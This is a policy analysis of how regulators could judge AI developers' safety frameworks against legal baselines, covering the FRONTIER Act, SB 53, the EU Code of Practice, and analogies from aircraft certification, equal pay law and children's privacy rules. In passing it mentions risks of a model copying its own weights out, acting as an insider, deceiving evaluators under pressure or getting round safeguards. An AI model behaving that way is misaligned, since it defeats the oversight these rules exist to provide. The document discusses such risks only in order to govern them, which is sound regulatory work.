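A developer that breaks a section 4 duty, for instance by leaving one of the nine topics out of its framework, can be fined up to $1 million a day. Failing the adequacy assessment is not on the bill's list of punishable violations. The developer must respond to the verifier's recommendations, report to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the assessment, and it can be fined for not doing so. But it may keep a model on the market after a verifier has found that the model's catastrophic risk outweighs its benefits. The government could issue an emergency order only if the risk were "present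 or impending".

The Under Secretary might be able to narrow this gap. The bill provides for regulations on the "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which could require developers to fix what a verifier finds. But the phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers and may concern only the verifiers' own conduct. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that criticised SB 53 as a federal model, objects that the bill lets developers decide whether to release seriously threatening models. The enforcement clauses support that criticism, except in emergencies.

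In practice, the itemised requirements would have most of the legal force, even though the overall standard is closer to what the public cares about. A rational developer would make sure its document was complete before spending money to reduce the remaining risk. A published finding of inadequate mitigation might change those priorities, since it could worry customers, insurers and courts.

### When a state law is "more protective"

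As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would preempt some state AI laws without requiring anyone to compare them with it. Section 9 would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. Stricter state laws would be preempted along with weaker ones. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets, which suggests that the word "new" is not meant to exempt existing laws.

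On that reading, the state equivalence clauses would lose most of their purpose, because few state duties would be left for a federal standard to replace. There could also be a period with very little protection. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that the preemption would be immediate and permanent, while the market for verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's timetable supports this, since its framework duty would begin a year after enactment and its adequacy assessments could begin as late as a year after the government licensed the first available verifier.

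On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a revised description of the bill. It calls instead for "floor preemption", under which the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The full revised text had not been released by late November. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and the bill will have to be reintroduced if the current Congress ends without passing it.

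A floor requires somebody to decide which law protects more, and many pairs of laws won't have a simple answer. Suppose a state requires incident reports within 24 hours but has no audit requirement, while the federal act requires reports within 72 hours and an audit every year. There are at least three ways to judge the state law:

| How "more protective" is judged | Result for the state's 24-hour deadline |
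|---|---|
| The state law must be at least as strict on every point | It falls, because the state has no audit |
| The two laws are compared as a whole | It survives only if faster reports are worth more than yearly audits |
| Each provision is compared separately | It survives |

The federal audit applies in every row because a federal floor binds developers whether or not the state law survives. The provision-by-provision approach therefore makes the most sense if the goal is protection. The state law's lack of an audit does no harm when federal law requires one, so it is little reason to strike down the state's useful deadline. An ordinary equivalence decision leaves no such fallback for a missing requirement.

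The approach would burden developers by requiring them to meet the strictest version of each provision found in any state where they operate. The combination could be more demanding than any single legislature intended. At a panel on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued for a consistent standard that companies can follow in all 50 states, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress matched them, federal and state law would seldom differ enough for the choice of test to matter, at least until a state tightened its rules again.

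Comparing provisions separately still leaves hard cases, because one provision can be stricter in one way and looser in another. A state might demand reports within 24 hours but only for incidents that injure someone, while the federal rule allows 72 hours and covers near misses. Penalties are also hard to compare, since the highest Illinois fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, while the federal maximum is $1 million but grows every day. Disclosure may be harder still, because a state law that made developers publish every detail of their safeguards would inform the public better but might also help attackers. The federal bill permits redactions partly for this reason.

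It is also unclear who would decide whether a state law improves on the federal regulations. Broadband Breakfast raised the question and found no answer in the material Trahan had released. If the final text doesn't settle this, judges will probably decide it in individual lawsuits, and a developer might wait years to learn which deadline applied. Congress could instead assign the decision to the Under Secretary, but that official would then be judging state laws against the official's own regulations.

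Under a federal floor, the state equivalence clauses would have a small role. A state provision would survive only if it protected more than the federal one, while the state could designate the federal one only if it was substantially equivalent or stricter. Both conditions can be met when the state provision is slightly more protective but the state can still treat the federal one as substantially equivalent. If the state provision were much more protective, the developer would have to comply with both laws.

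### Whether any bill accepts a developer's own framework

The FRONTIER Act as introduced has no clause that lets an official accept a developer's framework as equivalent to the minimum requirements. A developer that believes it has found a better method would still have to meet the requirements or persuade the Under Secretary to change the regulations for everyone.

One small exception to the pattern concerns reporting. Large developers would have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing and the Under Secretary agrees to. Agreeing to another schedule has the basic form of an equivalence decision, but the Under Secretary only has to find the schedule reasonable, and a reasonable schedule might provide less information than the default.

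Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks, incident reporting and greater transparency. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes no clause accepting a developer's own framework as equivalent. In the announcement, Jacobs objects that companies now "write their own rules" and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The sponsors were still taking advice on the legislative text, so they could yet add such a clause, although it would be hard to reconcile with what they have said.

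Representative Ted Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, auditing and disclosure with its own federal floor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Senate's drafts and Anthropic's draft bill may differ.

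## Dividing a baseline into requirements that can be compared

Before an official can apply any equivalence test, somebody has to decide what counts as one requirement, and that choice can determine the result. For example, eleven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared cover the security of model weights, so nearly every company passes if the requirement is only to address the subject. Stelling and colleagues, in their study for the research organisation SaferAI, scored the same companies on how fully their frameworks describe their security measures. Amazon got 74%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver 0%.

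### Weight security at three levels of detail

California's SB 53 treats weight security as a single objective. Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025) reproduces the law's list of ten matters on which a large developer must describe its approach. The seventh is how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

The European Commission's Code of Practice splits the same subject into five functions: general security of networks and devices, protection of the weights, control of the software people use to access them, defence against insiders (including the model itself), and checks that all of this works. These functions cover the Code's 25 security objectives, each with a list of techniques. Some techniques are very specific, such as rechecking who has access at least every six months.

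OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a good test case because the company wrote it to meet both SB 53 and the Code. It easily passes if weight security is a single objective, since it describes such measures as encryption, access controls and monitoring. It also does well on the five functions, because four of its headings closely follow the Code's and a sentence about "network, device, and personnel risks" covers general security. Its results on the list of techniques are much more mixed, as these six examples show.

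| Objective in the Code | Technique the Code lists | OpenAI's public text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model from copying itself out | Isolated environments (sandboxes) | Sandboxes, with outgoing connections restricted by default | Match |
| Keep intruders away from the hardware | Restricted access and regular inspections | Access controls and inspections | Match |
| Protect weights in storage and in transit | Encryption of at least 256 bits, with keys on a security chip | Encryption in storage and in transit | Can't tell |
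| Prevent unnecessary access through software | Access rights rechecked at least every six months | "Regular review" of access controls | Can't tell |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checks of training data for tampering | No mention | Gap |
| Test the defences against insiders | Periodic integrity tests of staff | No mention | Gap |

The public text also doesn't mention email filtering, rules on removable media, software updates, a register of every copy of the weights, or two of the techniques for protecting weights while a computer is using them. So at least eight of the 25 objectives have no matching technique. An official running an item-by-item test would approve this document if weight security were one item, but would reject it or at least ask for more if it were split into 25, even though OpenAI's actual security would be the same.

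The Code requires only a high-level description in the framework, and OpenAI calls its list of measures "non-exhaustive", so the gaps are not evidence that OpenAI is breaking the Code. The full list of security measures belongs in the model report that a signatory sends to the AI Office. An official who wants to compare techniques therefore needs that report.

Dividing a baseline into smaller items makes an item-by-item test harder to pass. If a framework had a 95% chance of matching each item, and the items were independent, it would pass a test of five items 77% of the time and a test of 25 items 28% of the time. The real drop would be smaller because items aren't independent. For example, a company that is careful about encryption is probably careful about access too.

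Larger items hide trade-offs between the measures they contain. If weight security is one item in an item-by-item test, an official can still let excellent encryption make up for missing background checks, which amounts to an overall test within that item. The division also matters for an openly overall test, because 25 rows on security will far outweigh one row on incident reporting if every row counts the same.

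### Choosing the unit

A sensible rule is to list two safeguards separately when they block different routes to harm, and together when either could block the same route. Encryption prevents a thief from reading a stolen disk but does nothing to stop an employee who is authorised to decrypt it, so encryption and staff vetting need separate rows. Email filtering and anti-phishing training both reduce the chance that an attacker tricks an employee, so they can share a row. A developer that is very good at one may reasonably do less of the other.

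By this rule, the Code's objectives are roughly the right size for security requirements, and its techniques work better as evidence. The Code already reflects this, since a signatory may replace a technique but not an objective. Assessing a whole baseline at this level of detail would be a lot of work, but feasible. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, which meant 780 judgments and more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions, but a regulator assessing one company would make only 65 judgments.

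The official should decide how to divide the baseline into requirements before reading the framework. A developer that divides it will choose broad requirements where it is weak, and a hostile reviewer can always find a narrow one that the developer fails. Some requirements may also not apply. The Code, for example, exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

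### A purpose and a measurable minimum

Each row needs a purpose, which says what harm the requirement is supposed to prevent, and a minimum that an official can check. For access to weights, a row might read:

- **Purpose:** people who no longer need access to the weights should not keep it.
- **Minimum:** no access right lasts more than six months unless somebody has rechecked it.

Suppose a developer issues access passes that expire after one day. It has no six-monthly review, so it would fail a row that named only the review, but it easily passes this one. A row that stated only the purpose would be too lenient, because a developer that rechecked access every five years could also claim to remove people who no longer need it.

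A minimum can be measurable and still be far too low. The December framework from xAI (2025), which the company declared compliant with SB 53, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. An official could check both numbers, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would meet the second condition. A minimum has to come from the baseline and an argument about harm, rather than from what the developer's models already achieve.

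Frameworks contain few such numbers. Stelling and colleagues scored no company above 10% for measurable thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. But a minimum can also be a condition without a number that an official can verify, such as "An outside team tried to steal the weights in the past year, and the developer fixed the weaknesses it found."

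Once the baseline is divided into rows, a gap analysis is mostly careful clerical work. The official copies the matching passage of the framework into each row, records whether it says "will" or "may", and notes the supporting evidence. The official then marks the framework as stronger than the baseline requirement, equal to it, weaker, not applicable or impossible to tell. If it is impossible to tell, the official should ask the developer, because treating the row as a pass encourages vague drafting and treating it as a failure punishes a company for leaving details out of a public document.

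The official should then go through the framework and list every protection that has no row in the table. A table built only from the baseline would leave these protections out, but whether they count still depends on the test the law prescribes.

### When the baseline only asks for a description

SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to each of the ten matters, so almost any text on the right subject matches the requirement. A finding that a framework is equivalent to this part of the law would therefore provide very little information about how much protection the framework offers.

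An official can get somewhat more out of the statute by breaking its purpose into parts. The clause on weights names two kinds of harm, modification and transfer, and two kinds of culprit, internal and external, so a good description should address all four combinations. The security passage in xAI's December 2025 framework covers theft and unauthorised transfer but doesn't mention modification, such as somebody secretly altering a model before release. The company may well guard against that, but its text leaves unclear whether the framework meets even a very undemanding baseline.

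A duty to describe doesn't set a level of protection, so the official can still find only that the framework discloses as much to the public as the law requires. If a legislature wants officials to judge whether protection is equivalent, it has to set the minimums itself or give an agency the power to write them, as the FRONTIER Act would. Without that power, an official who used the Code's 25 objectives to judge a framework under SB 53 would be holding the developer to requirements that California hasn't enacted.

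### What the SaferAI scores measure

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed attempt so far to divide frameworks into comparable parts. It groups 65 criteria under four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. The researchers weighted each criterion by how important they judged it to be.

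Each criterion has a checklist and a score from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the topic, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for exemplary treatment. Two researchers split the first round of scoring, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Some criteria accept alternative routes to the same objective. For instance, a company that doesn't commit to rigorous testing of its own can still get full marks if it commissions rigorous tests from outsiders.

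Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, well ahead of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, a conflict of interest that the study discloses. Eight of the twelve companies scored 20% or less, and none scored more than 50% in any of the four dimensions.

The study also calculates a score for an imaginary company that adopts the best commitment any of the twelve has made on each criterion. It would get 54%, three times the median. This figure depends heavily on the size of the units, as some arithmetic on the published scores shows:

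| What the imaginary company copies | Its score |
|---|---|
| The best whole framework | 34% |
| The best framework in each of the four dimensions | 37.5% |
| The best commitment on each of the 65 criteria | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues take the 54% as a sign that higher scores are feasible now. This is persuasive for any single commitment, because a developer can't easily call a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it. It is weaker evidence that one company could adopt all the commitments together. An official who built a baseline from all these commitments would also create a standard that every existing framework fails.

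Vague commitments lowered many scores because "we may consider" earns less credit than "we will". No company scored above 50% on promises to halt development when safeguards prove insufficient. Four companies scored 50%, including xAI, which had said only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system".

OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks had a different kind of loose commitment, a clause that let each company judge its safeguards partly by what competitors do. Anthropic's clause allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. For an equivalence decision, this is worse than ordinary vagueness because a framework with such a clause could match the baseline when it is approved and fall below it a month later, even if its text stays the same.

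The overall scores can't show whether a framework is equivalent to a law, because the criteria are not the law's and an average hides how the framework does on each legal duty. Amazon had the best score on security measures but only 18% overall, and neither number shows whether it meets a particular legal requirement on model weights. The choice of criteria can also reverse a ranking. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind in this study, while AI Lab Watch, a project that rates companies on a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

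The reasoning behind each score is more useful to a regulator than the score itself. For every company and criterion, the study quotes the relevant passages, explains what is missing and suggests an improvement. An official could produce a first draft of a gap analysis by rearranging this material under the duties in a particular statute. Stelling and colleagues suggest similar work for the EU's Code, which has some provisions that resemble their criteria. The material would need updating first, since the study assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

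### How developers match their own documents to the law

Anthropic now keeps two documents. It says its Frontier Compliance Framework serves SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary policy because they found it more comprehensive. An official deciding equivalence should be wary of doing the same, because the company may be able to drop any protection that appears only in the voluntary policy without breaking the law. Such a protection should count only if the developer agrees to be bound by it.

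OpenAI (2026) made a similar division in May, keeping its older Preparedness Framework alongside the new governance document. The new document is both OpenAI's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. It explains which legal terms correspond to OpenAI's own. Its term "systemic risk", for example, covers both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's. But it has no table matching each legal duty to a passage, so a reader has to build one.

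Such a table gives different results for SB 53 and the Code. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That is enough for SB 53, which only requires a developer to describe its approach to using third parties. The Code requires outside evaluators, with narrow exceptions, so a statement that OpenAI "may" seek outside input falls short.

The result also depends on the unit of comparison in the section on harmful manipulation, meaning the use of a model to distort people's behaviour or public opinion. If the requirement is only to cover this risk, OpenAI passes, because manipulation is one of the four risks in its document. But the Code also requires measurable risk tiers for it. OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach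 exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand. That may be right, and assessors should consider such arguments in an equivalence test, but the Code doesn't accept other criteria in place of tiers for this risk. The version that the AI Office receives could contain tiers that the public summary leaves out.

xAI (2026) replaced its December framework in June with one that follows the Code much more closely. Two consecutive sentences on residual risk are word for word the same as in OpenAI's document, which had come out a month earlier. One of them refers to "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI's document contains such tiers for three of its four risks, while xAI's public text doesn't set out any. Shared wording is not improper in itself. METR (2025) offers a sample framework, based mainly on the Code, that anybody may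 copy. But it means that an official can't treat a close match with the Code's language as evidence of what a company does.

Both companies also promise to report incidents within "the required deadlines". This matches every reporting law because it adopts whatever deadline the law sets, but it gives an official no separate deadline to compare with the statutory one. A developer that wanted its own rules to replace the statutory deadline would have to specify its own deadline.

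xAI's June framework improves on the December version on some topics. Its security goal now covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers, where the December version promised only to stop "a motivated non-state actor". But xAI removed the limits of 1 in 20 restricted questions and 1 in 2 dishonest answers without setting new numerical limits. A gap analysis by topic would probably rate the June version higher, while one based on measurable minimums would show a loss. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to its framework. The June document doesn't explain why xAI removed the limits, though the company may have published its reasons separately.

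## Testing each requirement separately

An item-by-item test compares two levels of protection in each respect i. The baseline requires the level b(i), and the framework provides the level f(i) if the developer follows it. The framework passes only if

f(i) ≥ b(i) for every respect i

In the invented example with five respects, each score is the difference f(i) − b(i). The framework fails only because it scores −2 on incident reporting, and it would still fail if its testing score rose from +2 to +20.

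For each requirement, the official only has to judge whether the framework is at least as good as the baseline, which they can often do without putting a number on either. Because they never add up scores across requirements, they don't have to decide how much extra testing would make up for a day's delay in reporting.

A framework that passes would also pass an overall test that adds up the five differences, whatever weight w(i) the official gave to each respect:

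w(1)[f(1) − b(1)] + … + w(5)[f(5) − b(5)] ≥ 0

If every difference and every weight is at least zero, no part of this sum can be negative. An item-by-item test therefore falsely accepts a framework only if the official misjudges a row, the rows leave out something important, or the requirements interact in ways that a sum doesn't capture. False rejection is more likely, because one weak row is enough for refusal however good the rest of the framework is.

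### Strict about purposes, flexible about means

A developer can pass this test without copying the baseline's methods. The invented developer, for example, uses resident outside evaluators instead of a yearly audit. American aircraft certification has an established procedure for such judgments.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft designs in the United States. Under section 21.21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, it can approve a design that doesn't meet a safety provision if other factors compensate and "provide an equivalent level of safety". The FAA judges equivalence for each provision separately, although those words alone might let excellent engines make up for poor emergency exits. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) requires a public memorandum for each finding of equivalence. The memorandum has to list the regulation that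 the design doesn't meet, describe the compensating features, and explain how they achieve the level of safety that regulation was meant to provide. The manufacturer has to supply the data.

One such finding concerns the Boeing 787's flap lever, which controls movable surfaces on the wings. A regulation requires this lever to be behind the throttles, but Boeing put it to their right. The FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding on the Wing Flap Control Lever* (2006) says the regulation is meant to prevent crews from using the wrong control by mistake, and concludes that Boeing's layout achieves this. The levers are further apart sideways than the regulation requires. A pilot has to lift the flap lever out of a notch before turning it, while the throttles only rotate. Seven earlier Boeing models with the same or a similar layout had flown more than 480 million hours without any reported problems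 with the levers' positions.

All of these reasons concern the risk of confusing the levers. The FAA tested this requirement on its own, with flexibility about how to meet it, and didn't offset the lever's position against an unrelated strength of the aircraft. An AI regulator could reason the same way but would rarely have such good evidence. A safeguard that worked on last year's model may not work on this year's, since a more capable model may find a way around it. The regulator would have to rely more on new attempts to break the safeguard than on its past record.

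The FAA's *Equivalent Level of Safety Finding for Escape Slide Inflation Times* (2005) comes closer to a trade-off. A regulation required the 787's escape slides to be ready within six seconds of starting to deploy, but Boeing wanted a design that might take longer. The FAA agreed on condition that the door and slide together would be ready within ten seconds of somebody activating the door. The regulations allowed ten seconds for opening the door alone, so if a slide began to inflate only after the door had opened, passengers could wait 16 seconds under the regulations but no more than ten under the alternative. Boeing could use a slower slide because the door's opening time and the slide's inflation time contribute to the same delay.

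The developer in the example might make a similar argument about incident reporting. The total time from the incident to the report matters most to everybody else, and that includes the time the developer takes to notice the incident. A developer that notices within an hour and reports four days later gives an earlier warning than one that takes two weeks to notice and then reports within 72 hours. But the FAA could combine the two times because its regulations limited both, whereas the baseline in the example has no limit on detection time, so the official can't tell how much credit fast detection deserves.

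An alternative method can also serve its purpose well but create a new danger. For example, a developer might replace the employees who read its AI agents' activity logs with another AI model. The model may catch more, but it needs wide access to the company's systems, and a baseline written for human reviewers may not cover that risk. Aircraft law addresses this problem by also requiring that no feature make the aircraft unsafe. The FAA writes special conditions for novel designs that existing standards don't adequately cover. An AI statute that allows alternative methods would need something similar.

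### Equal pay and the fear of leapfrogging

Judges have argued about item-by-item tests most thoroughly in equal pay cases. The leading case is *Hayward v. Cammell Laird Shipbuilders Ltd* (1988), decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Brownbill & Ors v St Helens & Knowsley Hospital NHS Trust* (2010) describes it in detail. Julie Hayward was a cook in a shipyard canteen. A tribunal found that her work was of equal value to that of male colleagues who were paid at a higher rate. Her employer replied that her contract as a whole was as good as theirs if it included things like sickness benefits and meal breaks in the comparison.

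Hayward lost before the tribunal and in two appeals, but the House of Lords decided in her favour. The Equal Pay Act 1970 gave a woman a claim if "any term" of her contract was less favourable than a similar term in a man's. Lord Mackay defined a term as a distinct provision with enough content for a court to compare its benefits with those of a similar provision. He treated basic pay as one term and compared it by the hour, since a weekly wage means little without the number of hours worked. An official dividing a safety baseline into rows also has to choose a unit of comparison.

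The lower courts had worried about leapfrogging. If Hayward got the men's pay and kept her better benefits, the men could then claim her benefits, and everybody would have the best parts of both contracts. Lord Goff accepted that this might happen, but he answered that the Act let an employer justify a difference that was genuinely due to a material factor other than sex, and that Parliament could amend the Act if it disliked the result. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, the government was still considering the decision that June. By 2010, Parliament had not amended the section.

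Lord Goff also objected to comparing contracts as a whole. He argued that if a court read "pay" broadly, almost any benefit would count and the comparison would have no clear limit. The European Court of Justice took a related view in the Barber case of 1990, reasoning that if national courts had to assess and compare every kind of benefit together, judicial review would be difficult and the right to equal pay would be less effective.

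In the 2010 case, the item-by-item test helped employees who already earned more overall. Female health care assistants got 133% of their basic rate for working on Saturdays, while male drivers and porters got 150%. But the hospital trust's spreadsheets showed that the women generally earned more per hour than the men once all pay was included. An employment judge compared the totals and rejected the women's claims. The appeal tribunal reversed this decision and compared the weekend rates separately. Employment Cases Update reports in *St Helens & Knowsley NHS Hospitals Trust v Brownbill & Ors* that the Court of Appeal upheld that approach in 2011.

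These cases are good evidence that courts can apply an item-by-item test for decades, but weaker evidence that it is the right test for safety. The Equal Pay Act was meant to stop sex discrimination, which an employer can hide in a total pay package, and the appeal tribunal acknowledged that ensuring a fair outcome isn't the Act's purpose. A safety law exists to reduce total harm, so a legislature has more reason to care about the overall result.

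Leapfrogging also works differently for AI. The invented developer has to improve its incident reporting and may keep its stronger testing, but nobody else gains a right to that testing. The process stops there unless the regulator raises every requirement to the level of the best developer. Every developer would then have to match one company's testing and another's security, and the baseline would move towards the imaginary company in Stelling and colleagues' study, which combined the best commitments of all twelve developers.

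### Children's privacy programmes

The US children's privacy rule includes a system of deemed compliance. The rule requires websites and online services to get parents' consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. Industry groups can write their own guidelines and submit them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for approval. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the rule's main requirements.

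Section 312.11, reproduced in the eCFR's *Safe harbor programs*, requires the group's guidelines to give children "substantially the same or greater protections" as those in the rule's main provisions. "Substantially" allows small differences, and the phrase alone might allow an overall comparison. But the group must also file a comparison of each provision with the matching part of its guidelines, so in practice the FTC starts from a gap analysis. After inviting public comment, the FTC must decide within 180 days of the application.

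The FTC approved its first three programmes in 2001 and had seven on its list by August 2021. An early concern was enforcement, more than the text of the guidelines. According to Winston & Strawn's *FTC Approves Sixth COPPA Safe Harbor Program*, some members of the public doubted that the kidSAFE programme could make its members comply. kidSAFE's operator changed the programme before the FTC approved it.

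The clearest failure came in 2021, when the FTC removed Aristotle International, a programme it had approved nine years earlier, in the first removal in two decades. The agency had warned Aristotle that it might not be monitoring its members well enough and found the reply inadequate. Aristotle withdrew after FTC staff said they would recommend revoking its approval. An FTC official also pointed to a conflict of interest, since such programmes collect fees from the companies they police. In MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*, Aristotle denied intentionally failing to follow the standards.

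The FTC said it was concerned about how Aristotle monitored its members, which a comparison of guidelines with the rule can't reveal. Section 312.11 requires an effective independent assessment of every member at least once a year, so monitoring was already a separate requirement. The FTC only needed enough information to notice when a programme stopped meeting that requirement.

The 2025 amendments are meant to provide that information, and the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) attributes them partly to the agency's enforcement experience. The old annual report relied on an aggregated summary of the assessments. A programme must now also identify every member and approved service, describe its business model, and send copies of consumer complaints about members breaking its guidelines. It must publish its member list and update it every six months, and from 2028 it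 must report every three years on the technology it uses to assess members. The FTC kept the provision-by-provision comparison.

### Binding corporate rules

In the children's privacy system, an industry group writes the rules for its members. Under Article 47 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a corporate group writes rules for itself, which is closer to an AI developer's situation. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the EU, but a multinational group can make them between its own companies if a data protection authority has approved its "binding corporate rules".

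The authority must approve the rules if they meet a fixed list of conditions. The rules must bind every member of the group and give individuals enforceable rights. They must also cover 14 listed matters, including complaints, audits, staff training and the group's cooperation with regulators. Each is required, so outstanding staff training can't make up for a missing complaints procedure.

Many of these conditions only tell a group what to specify, so a regulator could confirm that they're met without learning much about the protection people get. SB 53's list of topics has the same weakness. Other conditions demand more. For example, a company inside the EU has to accept liability for breaches by group members outside the EU, and it escapes liability only by proving that the member wasn't responsible for the event that caused the damage. An official can still verify this requirement from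 a document. A legislature that wants an item-by-item test for AI frameworks could write more requirements like this, which change who pays when something goes wrong.

### Why a regulator might prefer this test

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed something close to an item-by-item test for AI in August 2026. Its blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, would have a federal regulator set minimum standards for developers' frameworks in five risk domains: weapons that could cause mass casualties, offensive cyber capability, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomy, including loss of control. The regulator could add domains but not remove them. For each domain, a framework would have to explain how the developer evaluates the risk, why its methods are sufficient, which results trigger a response, and when the developer notifies the authorities.

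Five domains with three kinds of detail each give at least 15 rows. Dividing a baseline this way is useful because a single row for testing can hide large differences between risks. For example, a developer that tests thoroughly for help with cyberattacks but hardly at all for manipulation could still pass.

Predictability is one advantage of fixed rows like these. A developer can check its framework against them before applying, and if it is refused, it knows exactly what to fix. It can also cite earlier decisions. When Boeing asked for permission to use slower slides on the 787, it could point to similar findings the FAA had made for versions of the 767 and 777. Precedents are less useful under an overall test because each decision depends on a different combination of strengths and weaknesses.

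Separate tests also make an official's reasons easier for a court to review. If an official refuses the invented developer, the judge has to decide whether reporting after 15 days protects people as well as reporting within 72 hours, but not whether the official gave testing the right weight. The European Court of Justice saw this advantage in equal pay cases. It matters more for AI because few judges have the expertise to re-weigh a whole safety framework.

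The best argument for testing each requirement separately is that it prevents hidden trade-offs. Fast incident reports help protect people from other companies' models, while better testing mainly protects them from that developer's own. If an official lets one make up for the other, some people gain protection while others lose it, and a single total score would not reveal this trade-off. A legislature may reasonably want to make such choices itself.

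ARI applies the same principle over time. Under its blueprint, no revision of the standards could leave the public with a smaller safety margin than the previous version did. The regulator could relax a technical requirement if advances in safety made it unnecessary, so this rule also fixes the purpose and leaves the means flexible. The blueprint doesn't explain how to measure a safety margin, however, and an official who wanted to relax a standard would have to make a difficult judgment about risk. The whole system, including this rule, would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

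The blueprint would also settle how to judge whether a state law is more protective, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have left open. Compliance with a federal duty would satisfy a state duty only if both covered the same conduct and the federal duty protected people at least as well. A developer that complied with a federal audit requirement would therefore still have to meet a state's 24-hour reporting deadline.

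### Does the test freeze methods?

Critics of item-by-item tests argue that they keep everyone using the baseline's methods. The children's privacy programmes provide some evidence for this. Public Knowledge (2024), an advocacy group, told the FTC that the programmes often just mirror the rule and have encouraged companies to stagnate. It also argued that the programmes have an incentive to be lenient, because companies will choose the least demanding one if all offer the same legal benefit.

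This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a programme has little reason to exceed the rule whether its provisions are compared one by one or overall. Doing more gives its members no extra legal protection. An overall test would let the programme offer a different mixture of protections, but the total would probably stay close to the minimum.

Aircraft certification suggests that an item-by-item test can accept new methods if each item states a purpose. It can also improve the rules. Under the FAA's procedures, identical findings on many projects are a sign that the agency should issue general guidance. AIN's *FAA High Altitude Airports* reports that the FAA repeatedly made separate equivalence findings for cabin pressure systems on aircraft that use airports above 8,000 feet, then proposed changing the regulations to make requests for such findings unnecessary.

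The flap lever is a less encouraging case. Officials noted in 2006 that the regulation on its position had hardly changed since an earlier aviation code, although seven Boeing models had flown with the same or a similar arrangement. A manufacturer with Boeing's experience can manage the extra paperwork, but a newcomer may prefer to follow the text. An AI regulator should therefore publish its findings and revise a row once it has accepted the same alternative several times. ARI's blueprint provides for periodic revisions, but these could discourage a developer from demonstrating a stronger method, since the method might become compulsory. The developer might accept this more easily because its competitors would have to adopt the method too.

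### Does it reward paperwork?

A company that is good at writing documents can fill every row of a gap analysis without protecting anybody. This is a serious problem for AI frameworks because many of them promise only that the company "may" do something. But an overall test that relies on the same documents is just as easy to pass this way, and may be easier, since persuasive writing about testing can also distract assessors from weak security.

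Regulators can reduce the problem by adding rows about practice, such as whether an outside team has recently tried to steal the model weights. The Aristotle case suggests that regulators need regular evidence for these rows after approval, though it doesn't prove that every approved programme was a formality. In Bloomberg Law's *FTC Safe Harbors Work for Children's Online Privacy Protection*, the operator of a programme called PRIVO rejected the accusation of rubber-stamping and wrote that its members spend engineering and legal time fixing problems. PRIVO depends on the system for its business, so its account is not independent evidence.

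An item-by-item test requires evidence for every row, even when everybody agrees that the row matters little. An overall test could avoid this extra work. A regulator with a small staff and 65 rows to check will be tempted to read the documents and skip the inspections. A shorter list with good evidence would probably protect the public better.

### Does it refuse safer frameworks?

This is the hardest objection to answer. Suppose the invented developer's extra testing does more good than its late reports do harm. Refusing its framework is then a false rejection, and the public could end up worse off if the developer responds by dropping that testing.

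A developer can often fix the requirement its framework fails. Reporting an incident within 72 hours takes little work compared with testing an advanced AI model, and faster reports don't weaken the tests. If a developer was refused but still wanted approval, it would speed up its reports, and the public would get both strong testing and prompt reporting. Letting developers choose how to meet each requirement would prevent other false rejections, as it did for Boeing's slides.

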